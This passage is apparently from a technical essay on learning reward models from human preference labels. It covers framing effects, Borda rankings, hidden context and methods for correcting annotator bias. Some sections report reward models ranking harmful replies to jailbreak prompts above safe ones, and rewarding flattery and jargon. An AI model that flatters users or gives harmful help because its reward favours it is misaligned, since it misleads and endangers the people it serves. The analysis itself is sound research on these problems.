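| A and B | A | B | Unranked |
| A and C | A | A | A above C |
| B and C | C | B | Unranked |
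| D and any other | The other | The other | D below |

The rule keeps four of the six comparisons. "Unranked" does not mean tied, because if A tied with B and B tied with C, A would have to tie with C. A reward model can't represent this pattern, because its scores force a ranking.

"Never" is also too strict for noisy labels. If an annotator makes a mistake 5% of the time and compares a good reply with gibberish 20 times, she has a 64% chance of picking the gibberish at least once, which would leave even this pair unranked. A designer could instead require a majority in every admitted frame, but the ranking could then contain loops.

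The result depends heavily on which frames she includes. Including another frame can remove a ranking but never add one between options she has already compared. Dropping the "prefer" question puts A above B, and dropping the "like" question puts B above A. Bernheim and Rangel call dropping frames "pruning" and acknowledge that patterns of choice can't determine which frames to drop. In their example, someone chooses one option in advance and another at the time. Some analysts would trust the earlier choice because it avoids temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate rewards properly only in the moment.

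They do offer a test for separating the features of an option from the conditions of choice, which is to ask what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner chooses it for you, so colour is a feature of the car. The moment at which you would have chosen is a condition of choice, because it depends on you making the decision.

When applied to annotation, the test counts length and bold text as features of a reply, because the user receives them too. Screen position and the neighbouring reply are conditions of choice, because the user usually sees only one reply. An annotator's hunger would also be a condition of choice. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as relevant to welfare when someone is choosing lunch, but an annotator's hunger doesn't make a reply better or worse for the user.

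Guidelines are harder to classify. They are conditions of choice that users never see, but the designer wrote them to change what annotators pick, so she is unlikely to disregard their influence. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* goes further and argues, against both frameworks, that frames themselves matter for welfare.

### The mix of frames can decide the ranking

Standard training leaves no pair unranked, because it pools the labels from all frames. Return to the annotators who pick A 70% of the time in frame f and 40% in frame g. If a share w of the labels comes from f, the overall share for A is

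0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.3w,

which exceeds one half only if w is more than one third.

| Labels from f | Labels for A | Learned gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |

Suppose f is a computer screen with the replies side by side, and g is a phone with one reply above the other. A contractor who recruits more phone users could then reverse the learned ranking, even though annotators on each device choose as before.

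The designer's response should depend on which reading is right. If one frame distorts a latent preference, she should use the other, which favours either A by 0.85 points or B by 0.41. If annotators have firm preferences that depend on context, she needs a separate score for each context. If they have no preference, the figures measure only the influence of the display.

The pooled figure makes most sense for weak, constructed preferences, but even then she has to say which mix of frames it should represent. When f and g are the two screen orders, an even split treats the replies equally. There is no such natural split between phones and computers, or between two wordings of a question.

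### Borda count

The same problem arises with many replies and many influences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples in the paper include who the annotator is, which objective she is judging by, and errors in her reasoning. An unrecorded frame also fits the definition.

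Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context provably ranks replies by their Borda count. Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator picks it over another reply, with hidden contexts weighted by how often they occur in the data.

The proof rests on what happens when training has finished. Write p(a, b) for the share of labels that favour reply a over reply b. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the loss is at its minimum when, for every reply a,

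sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of σ(r_a − r_b).

The left side adds up the reply's actual win rates against all its rivals, and the right side adds up the win rates the model predicts. Raising r_a always raises the right side, so a reply with a higher average win rate must get a higher score. The model matches each reply's total but not necessarily its win rate against any particular rival.

This can produce a surprising ranking. Consider the annotator who orders the replies A, C, B when asked which she likes and B, A, C when asked which she prefers. Suppose we leave out the gibberish and 40% of the labels come from the "like" question.

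| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The annotator picks B over each of the other options 60% of the time, but A has the highest average win rate because she always picks it over C. The fitted model scores A about 0.3 points above B and so predicts that she will pick A over B 58% of the time, when she does so 40% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

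The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, that labels are unlimited, and that the scores can take any values. Real datasets only approximate these conditions. If the designer compared A with C twice as often as the other pairs, A's lead over B would grow from 0.3 points to about 0.5, so her selection of pairs affects the ranking as well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of replies and changes as developers collect more data.

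Hidden context doesn't always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every reply's value, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The learned ranking can be wrong when the context's effect depends on what the replies contain, as it would if reading on a phone made annotators less patient with long answers.

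In that case, no method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, because a label doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose one unit of value by reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten. Including the information is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. The labels would be the same if the poorer students gained only one unit, and then leaving it out would be better on average.

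Siththaranjan and colleagues also used HH-RLHF to test the effect of mixing, since its annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both together. They gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of prompts, and the model trained on harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%. The combined model, which was trained without a record of the instruction behind each label, did so for 25.1%.

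## Adjusting the reward model for systematic distortion

Correcting for random flips takes only an error rate, because slips favour neither reply. To correct for a frame, a designer also has to know which reply it favours and by how much. If she has recorded the frame behind each label, she can add it to the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 1, the log-odds of a choice normally equal the score gap. Let b_f be the amount by which frame f shifts the log-odds towards A. Then

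log-odds of choosing A in frame f = (r_A − r_B) + b_f.

The score gap should now measure what annotators think of the replies, and b_f captures the effect of the display. These two influences on annotators' choices are hard to tell apart.

### Two equations and three unknowns

Take the annotators who pick A 70% of the time in frame f and 40% of the time in frame g. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so

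(r_A − r_B) + b_f = 0.85

(r_A − r_B) + b_g = −0.41.

These are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other shows that the frame effects differ by about 1.25, but the gap itself could be anything. To get a number, the designer has to assume something about the frames:

| Assumption | b_f | b_g | Score gap | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame f is neutral | 0 | −1.25 | 0.85 | A |
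| The effects cancel | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.22 | A |
| Frame g is neutral | 1.25 | 0 | −0.41 | B |

All three rows fit the labels perfectly. They also predict the same held-out labels, so testing the model on those wouldn't distinguish between them.

More pairs don't help either. Suppose each frame shifts choices towards the warmer reply by an amount that stays the same across pairs. A second pair of warm and blunt replies adds two equations and only one unknown, which makes four of each, but the equations still have no unique solution. Adding one point to both gaps in favour of warmth and subtracting one from both frame effects leaves every prediction unchanged. The designer can use the extra pair to check whether the frames differ by 1.25 everywhere, but not to work out how much of the apparent liking for warmth comes from the annotators and how much from the frames.

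Screen order is easy to correct for because its two frames are symmetric. If f puts A on the left and g puts it on the right, an advantage for the left side helps A in f and hurts it equally in g. The effects cancel, and the gap is 0.22. Shuffling the replies and pooling the labels gives nearly the same gap, 0.20. Phones and computers lack this symmetry, as do the states of mind that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss.

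### Why watching people more closely doesn't solve it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result. They describe a person by her reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and her planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, habits and biases. They imagine an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help him.

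Even this observer can't work out her reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly the behaviour he sees. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour.

For an annotator who always picks A in frame f and B in frame g, the observer could give at least three odd explanations:

- She values nothing, and clicking this way is just what she does.
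- She is perfectly rational, and values submitting A in f and B in g.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, and values the opposite.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and by that measure all three are among the simplest available, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite.

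They also argue that the account we would call reasonable is longer, because it has to include facts about her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last claim is a conjecture. The argument about simplicity also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A designer's view of which labels are distorted could therefore also depend on framing.

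Correction is still possible, but every correction requires an assumption that didn't come from the labels. Training on the raw labels also requires one, namely that annotators are rational apart from some noise.

### Learning the biases from data

A designer could try to learn annotators' biases instead of listing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around a small grid. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a learner had to infer their values from the moves. There were twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and six of the twelve also acted with some randomness.

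Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to assume, in both of their methods, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One method also assumed that the learner knows the true rewards in some tasks, where it can first study the person's biases. The other assumed that people are close to optimal, so it started from a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit people's behaviour.

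They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that could be collected by acting on the inferred values. The average was 89.5% when the rewards for some tasks were known, and about 86% with the near-optimal starting point. Assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0%. When they removed the near-optimal starting point and trained everything together, the score fell to 2.6%. The learner could still imitate the moves, but nothing in the training favoured the true rewards over the many others that fitted.

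The neural network used to model the person's planning was also imprecise. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model of planning scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the method with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their results support learning more than that conclusion suggests. Across all twelve kinds of person, the exact model averaged only 71.9%, because it scored about 9% on two of the noisy ones. An exact model therefore does better if it correctly describes how the person plans, but can do far worse otherwise.

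In annotation, the equivalent of a task with known rewards is a pair whose score gap the designer already knows. Suppose she is sure that two replies, one warm and one blunt, are equally good, but annotators in frame g pick the warm one 60% of the time. Then b_g is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap for the original pair becomes −0.41 − 0.41 = −0.81, so B is better, and by more than in any row of the table above. The model also predicts that annotators in frame f will pick the warm reply from the tied pair 84% of the time, which she can check.

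This correction depends on frames affecting both pairs equally. Shah and colleagues call their version of that assumption strong, since people may have different biases for different tasks. The correction also depends on the designer's existing answers for the calibration pairs, because labels now count as distorted if they depart from those answers. Using the designer's answers as the standard is easy to defend for arithmetic but much harder for warmth.

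A designer who knew the bias could learn from distorted choices instead of discarding them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with a hole in the ground and two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her move doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she values more, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her choice than from the rational person's.

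### Discounting labels that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide which labels to trust. One bias they consider is the conjunction fallacy. In the standard example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

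Their method has four steps:

1. A language model acting as judge reads the prompt, both answers and the label. It produces a score D between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice.
2. A formula turns the score into a rationality parameter for that label, β = logistic(k(θ − D)). The threshold θ sets where distrust begins, and k sets how abruptly.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels, each with its own β.
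4. A language model trains against the finished reward model.

For the larger of their two datasets, they set k to 30 and θ to 0.40. A label's β is then almost 1 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.002 when D is 0.6, which in practice is close to a hard cutoff.

The score depends both on whether the question invites a bias and on which answer the annotator chose. An annotator who gets the Linda problem right gives an especially useful label, and the method keeps it.

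No annotators took part in the experiment. Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions written to provoke known biases and reduced each to two answers, one designated as correct and one typical of the bias. They then simulated the labels, usually with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. CogBias, the larger dataset, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. These are the percentages of correct answers that the trained models gave on it:

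| Correct to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before this training. Ordinary training on mostly biased labels therefore eliminated almost all of its correct answers, while corrected training raised its accuracy. Accuracy on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed.

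The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions, with only 21 in the test set. The corrected model got 49.2% right, compared with 9–10% for fixed values of β. It was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with so few questions that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The method works only where the judge can recognise the bias. On CogBias, the judge picked out the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with fixed β for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The baseline was already near 2%, so accuracy could hardly have fallen, which weakens Horter and colleagues' reassurance that a poor judge at least did no further damage. On those four biases, the model was probably much worse than if it had never been trained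 on the labels.

### Scaling the gap or weighting the loss

Horter and colleagues call β a weight and write of "downweighting" suspicious labels. The loss they list among their training settings is

loss = −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)),

in which β multiplies the score gap. A true weight would multiply the whole loss:

loss = −β log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

With a β of zero, both versions ignore the label, and with a β of 1 they are identical. In between they behave differently. Take one question with one correct label and three biased ones, and let d be the score gap in favour of the correct answer. The weighted loss is lowest when the pushes from the two sides balance,

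β_correct × σ(−d) = 3 × β_biased × σ(d),

which gives d = ln(β_correct / 3β_biased). If β scales the gap, the condition is instead

β_correct × σ(−β_correct × d) = 3 × β_biased × σ(β_biased × d).

Solving both for a few values gives these gaps:

| β for the correct label | β for the biased labels | d if β weights the loss | d if β scales the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
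| 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −10.99 |

In both versions, the correct answer wins only if the biased labels have less than a third of the correct label's β. But the size of the gap can differ, as the last row shows. If the judge rates all four labels as equally unreliable, weighting leaves the gap unchanged, because the labels still split three to one, while scaling makes it ten times larger in favour of the biased answer. Under the formula, annotators with a low β barely notice differences, so 75% agreement among them implies a very large difference.

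A judge that can't tell which answer is more biased would score both near 0.5, and with Horter and colleagues' settings each label would get a β of about 0.05. The loss would then be lowest with a gap of about 23 points in favour of the biased answer. Training would probably stop long before reaching that gap, since these labels affect the model very weakly, but the gap is in the wrong direction and grows as the judge rates the label less reliable.

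One of their own tests on BRU fits this analysis. When they set β only by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, every label on a question got much the same β. The model answered 9.4% correctly, no better than the 9.9% with β fixed at 1. Setting β only by the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, any positive β means that annotators choose the better answer at least half the time, so no such β can describe annotators who pick the worse answer three times out of four. Horter and colleagues' method lets β depend on which answer the annotator chose, but then the probabilities of the two choices no longer sum to 100%. In the third row of the table, the formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 46% chance of choosing the biased one, a total of 130%. The formula therefore no longer describes how annotators behave, and works more like a filter that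 keeps labels that match the judge's assessment.

The filter is so sharp that the reward model may be learning mostly from the judge. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed values of β, random values and the untrained model, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so the experiment doesn't show what the labels contributed.

A label counts as distorted here if the judge thinks the chosen answer shows a recognised bias. Horter and colleagues also used the designated answers to choose k and θ. For CogBias, they reversed the judge's scores on biases where 20 marked examples per bias showed it to be systematically wrong. Relying on designated answers is reasonable for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the correct answer. The warm and blunt replies have no designated answer, so although a judge might call a liking for warmth a bias, the designer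 would have nothing to check that judgement against. The risk of paternalism, which Horter and colleagues acknowledge, is greatest in such cases.

### Training against unwanted features

A designer can decide that a particular feature shouldn't earn reward, instead of judging each label. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to increase the feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people then compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

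Four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average across the five features, and over 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement would remain even with a perfect reward model. If each person has a 70% chance of picking the more popular answer, a majority of three people will pick it only 78% of the time.

The results for jargon suggest how a reward model can become distorted even when nobody has mislabelled anything. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. But people were less favourable to jargon when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated it. Jargon in the training data probably accompanied other things that people liked, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon too.

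The remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds new training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had a language model add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. If w is the reward for jargon and q is the gap between the two original answers, the loss on a new pair is

loss = −log σ(q − w).

Lowering w always reduces this loss, so the new pairs push the reward for jargon down however low it already is. Only the rest of the training data counteracts this. How far the reward falls depends partly on how many new pairs the designer adds.

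After this training, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so reducing both preferences moved the models further from the human majority.

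Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, which is accurate if the majority vote is the standard. The new training pairs are based on a different standard, under which every increase in the feature is a fault, whatever people think of it. The two standards are compatible for jargon but conflict for flattery, where a designer has to decide whether the problem is the reward model's lower agreement with people or people's liking for flattery.

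Other methods adjust the reward model more directly, though the designer again starts by identifying the distortion. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, and favoured particular models' styles and certain answer orders. They removed simpler biases by making a linear change to the reward model's internal representations after training, which took little labelled data and didn't reduce the model's overall quality. They report that other biases resist this method.

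A written rubric makes the standard easier to inspect. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward comes from scores on explicit criteria, so a designer can see how much flattery contributes and penalize it. The researchers tested the penalty by asking models to evaluate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. With stronger penalties, the two evaluations differed less than those of several comparison models, but they still differed. A rubric also makes it harder for the reward model to learn biases that depend on features the rubric leaves out, though presumably it also makes it harder to learn good qualities that nobody thought to include.

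### Showing the disagreement instead of removing it

All the methods above need someone to specify the distortion. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, does not, at least at the start. It gives each reply a range of possible values, whereas standard training merges all the contexts behind the labels into one Borda ranking.

In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each reply, and assumes that its value varies with the hidden context along a bell curve. The probability of choosing A over B is then

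P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose half the labels come from frame f and half from frame g, so that annotators pick A 55% of the time overall. The means could be 0.13 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 1.3 apart with a combined spread of 10. The labels for this pair can't distinguish these, so the model has to learn the spread from other comparisons. A reply with a wide spread will sometimes lose to poor replies and beat excellent ones.

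Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the result with r², the share of the variation in value that comes from the replies rather than from hidden context. On HH-RLHF, the simpler version of their method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without information about which instruction the annotator had followed for each label.

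A designer can use r² to compare datasets, but its absolute values mean less. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of values, gave an r² of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of labels. An r² of 0.53 doesn't show that hidden context causes 47% of the variation in what annotators think.

Detecting the conflict didn't by itself reduce harmful choices. Using average values, the two versions ranked the harmful reply higher for 30.5% and 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Ranking replies by a pessimistic value, the level that a reply's value falls below in only 1% of contexts, cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

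For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the pessimistic value is μ − 2.33s. A reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.65, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.16, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean.

Under this method, no label counts as distorted, because each one reflects a reply's value in some context. The designer makes her judgement later, when she decides to penalise replies whose value varies a lot. The penalty is useful against jailbreaks, where a reply can be both very helpful and very harmful, but it is the same whatever causes the variation. A reply that annotators like on computers and dislike on phones loses points just as a dangerous one does, and so does a reply that a minority badly needs and everyone else finds slightly annoying.

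## Changing how annotators are asked

A designer who suspects a distortion can change the screen, the question or the instructions before the distortion affects the labels. Some of these changes need no assumption about which reply is better.

### Shuffling the replies

The least controversial change is to randomize which reply appears on the left. Hardly anyone would argue that position should count, and shuffling takes almost no effort. With 10,000 pairs of a warm and a blunt reply, shuffling will almost always put the warm one on the left in 49% to 51% of pairs. Very little of annotators' bias toward the left reply can then be mistaken for a preference for warmth.

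Shuffling turns the order effect into noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose the warm reply is better by one point of log-odds, and being on the left adds another point. Annotators will pick the warm reply 88% of the time when it's on the left and 50% of the time when it's on the right. The average is 69%, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a gap of 0.80 points. To recover the full point, the designer has to record the positions and include them in the model.

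That record also helps the designer find annotators who aren't reading. Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when someone gives an answer just good enough to get through the task, and Ghafouri and colleagues list randomised order as the way to detect it. If an annotator clicks on the left without reading on a fraction s of pairs and judges the content of the rest, she will pick the left-hand reply ½ + s/2 of the time. A rate of 60% would suggest that she didn't read a fifth of her pairs. The designer should calculate this rate for each annotator, because left-clickers and right-clickers cancel out in the total.

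Shuffling the queue of pairs is less effective. It stops the same pairs from always reaching annotators late in the day, but if tired annotators favour warm replies, those replies still have an advantage.

### Repeating and rewording the question

A designer can show an annotator the same pair again in a later session to see whether she gives the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this to detect non-attitudes, and recommend asking equivalent questions in different words to detect constructed preferences. How often answers change on repeated pairs also serves as a baseline for how often they change on reworded questions.

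Repeats are fairly cheap. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, so 1,000 repeats would cost at least $1,000. If the answers were independent, they would measure an agreement rate of around 68% to within three percentage points. Testing a rewording can take more labels. Detecting a 10-point change in how often annotators pick the warmer reply, with 80% probability, takes about 400 independent labels for each wording, and detecting a 3-point change takes about 4,400. A modest audit could therefore miss small effects of wording that might still influence a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels.

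Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out that consistent annotators may still be judging the wrong quality. To check for this, a designer could ask annotators what they took "helpful" to mean and, with enough data, test whether groups who judge most items alike disagree on particular ones. Psychometricians call this pattern differential item functioning.

It can also be unclear whether two versions of a question are equivalent. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared people's judgements of the same content as text and as speech. Listeners were less biased towards length and used more user-focused criteria, and agreement between the two modes was close to chance. This may be more than a framing effect, since a long answer really is more tiresome to listen to than to skim. It therefore makes sense to collect labels in the mode that users will have rather than average the two.

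### Letting annotators abstain

A "no preference" button lets an annotator avoid inventing an answer, but the designer then has to decide what to do with the abstentions.

She could treat an abstention as half a label for each reply. The loss is then

loss = −½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A),

which is smallest when the scores are equal. This is right if the annotator thinks the replies are equally good. But if she can't tell which of two answers about tax law is correct, it pulls together the scores of a true answer and a false one. A designer should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate options, and discard only the second.

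*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on how people use a "can't tell" button. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van in a simple computer game. Ten people who had received no rule for choosing answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs. Ten others, whom the researchers had taught to add up the points along each path, did so for only 3. Abstentions therefore depend on both how clear the question is and whether people have a view.

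However, an annotator paid per item can use the button to skip hard pairs. If the designer drops those pairs, the remaining data will overrepresent easy ones.

### Asking how strongly, and allowing more time

Rating the strength of a preference keeps information that a simple choice discards, but researchers have to decide how to convert the ratings into probabilities. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions (2021)*, 62 people compared pairs of videos on a scale from 0, the strongest preference for the first video, to 10, the strongest preference for the second. The researchers converted 0 to a 90% probability of preferring the first video, 5 to 50% and 10 to 10%, with even steps in between.

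Under the Bradley-Terry model, 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points. If the researchers had chosen 99% for the top of the scale, the same answer would have meant a gap of 4.6. The conversion also treats strength of preference as probability, though an annotator can be certain that one reply is only slightly better. A strength scale is safer for ordering one person's preferences than for measuring how far apart two replies are, particularly if some annotators use the ends freely and others avoid them.

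More time for deliberation should reduce careless errors, but it should also make constructed preferences look stronger. The annotator from the earlier example picks the warm reply 75% of the time because its kindness is the first thing to occur to her three times in four. If she waits for three independent considerations and goes with the majority, she picks it 84% of the time, and with five she picks it 90% of the time. The fitted gap grows from 1.1 points to 1.7 and then 2.2, although what she cares about has not changed. Pooling quick and slow labels would therefore mix two scales.

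There is little direct evidence on whether deliberation improves pairwise labels, but the extra time and expense are easier to estimate. In a study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants who first learned an explicit method for choosing took about twice as long and received twice the pay.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

In most work on reward modelling, researchers try to fit the model to people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose in the way the model assumes.

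In their game, a van drives around a grid. Each move subtracts one point on plain road and two on brick. Coins add one point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of paths, mostly three moves long.

The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, which is the total reward along each path:

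P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(return₁ − return₂).

The alternative is that they compare regret, meaning how much worse a path is than the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (reward so far + best total from the end)

P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose the best route from the start would earn 46 points. Path 1 goes straight towards the destination. It loses 3 points, but 49 are available from where it ends. Path 2 takes a detour to collect coins that cancel its costs, so it loses nothing, but only 45 points are available from its end. Path 2's partial return is 3 points higher, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose it 95% of the time. Path 1 has a regret of 0 and path 2 a regret of 1, so the regret model predicts that people will choose path 1 73% of the time.

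The researchers tried three interventions:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This requires knowing the true rewards, so it only tests whether influence is possible.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice and feedback. They then asked which path had the higher "score so far" (for partial return) or the higher "biggest possible final score" (for regret).
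- They changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

One follow-up tested the training on a new spaceship game, and the other tested the questions on a version of the van game with tunnels that led to random places. When luck affects the outcome, regret measures how good the decision was, while a third model, change in expected return, measures how things turned out, including where the van ended up.

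Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured conformity by checking how well the target model, given the true rewards, predicted people's choices. They also trained reward functions on the labels and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving, defined as at least 90% of the way from random to perfect driving.

| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Did choices fit the target better? | Was the learned reward better? |
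|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
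| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The largest groups of annotators saw an intervention that nobody could use in practice. Changing the question had small effects, and not always the intended ones. In the tunnel game, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage choices that fit the change-in-expected-return model, but it shifted choices significantly only towards the regret model.

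Training annotators in the partial return model made their choices fit it better, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a point to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference between their totals, so the labels can't be used to tell whether driving loses or earns points. A path that ends early helps to settle this, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included one. The researchers conclude that all the training interventions led to better-aligned rewards, which their own results contradict.

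In the new game the mismatch was reversed. The learned reward improved, but choices fitted the regret model no better. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. Fatigue could explain why the fit didn't improve, but not why the learned reward did.

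With groups this small, some of the differences may be due to who was in them. The significance tests for training and question wording compared individual labels, but up to 500 labels came from only nine or ten people, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of comprehension or attention. In the first training experiment, they replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

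### Better measurement or manufactured labels?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that their interventions are meant to leave people's values alone and change only how people turn them into choices, so that an algorithm with fixed assumptions can interpret those choices correctly. They see this as a way to bring people's choices closer to the model's assumptions, since no model of human choice will ever be perfect.

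Their experiments give this answer some support. All the participants had learned the same point values, so the researchers could compare the learned rewards with a known standard. Most of the interventions brought the rewards closer to that standard.

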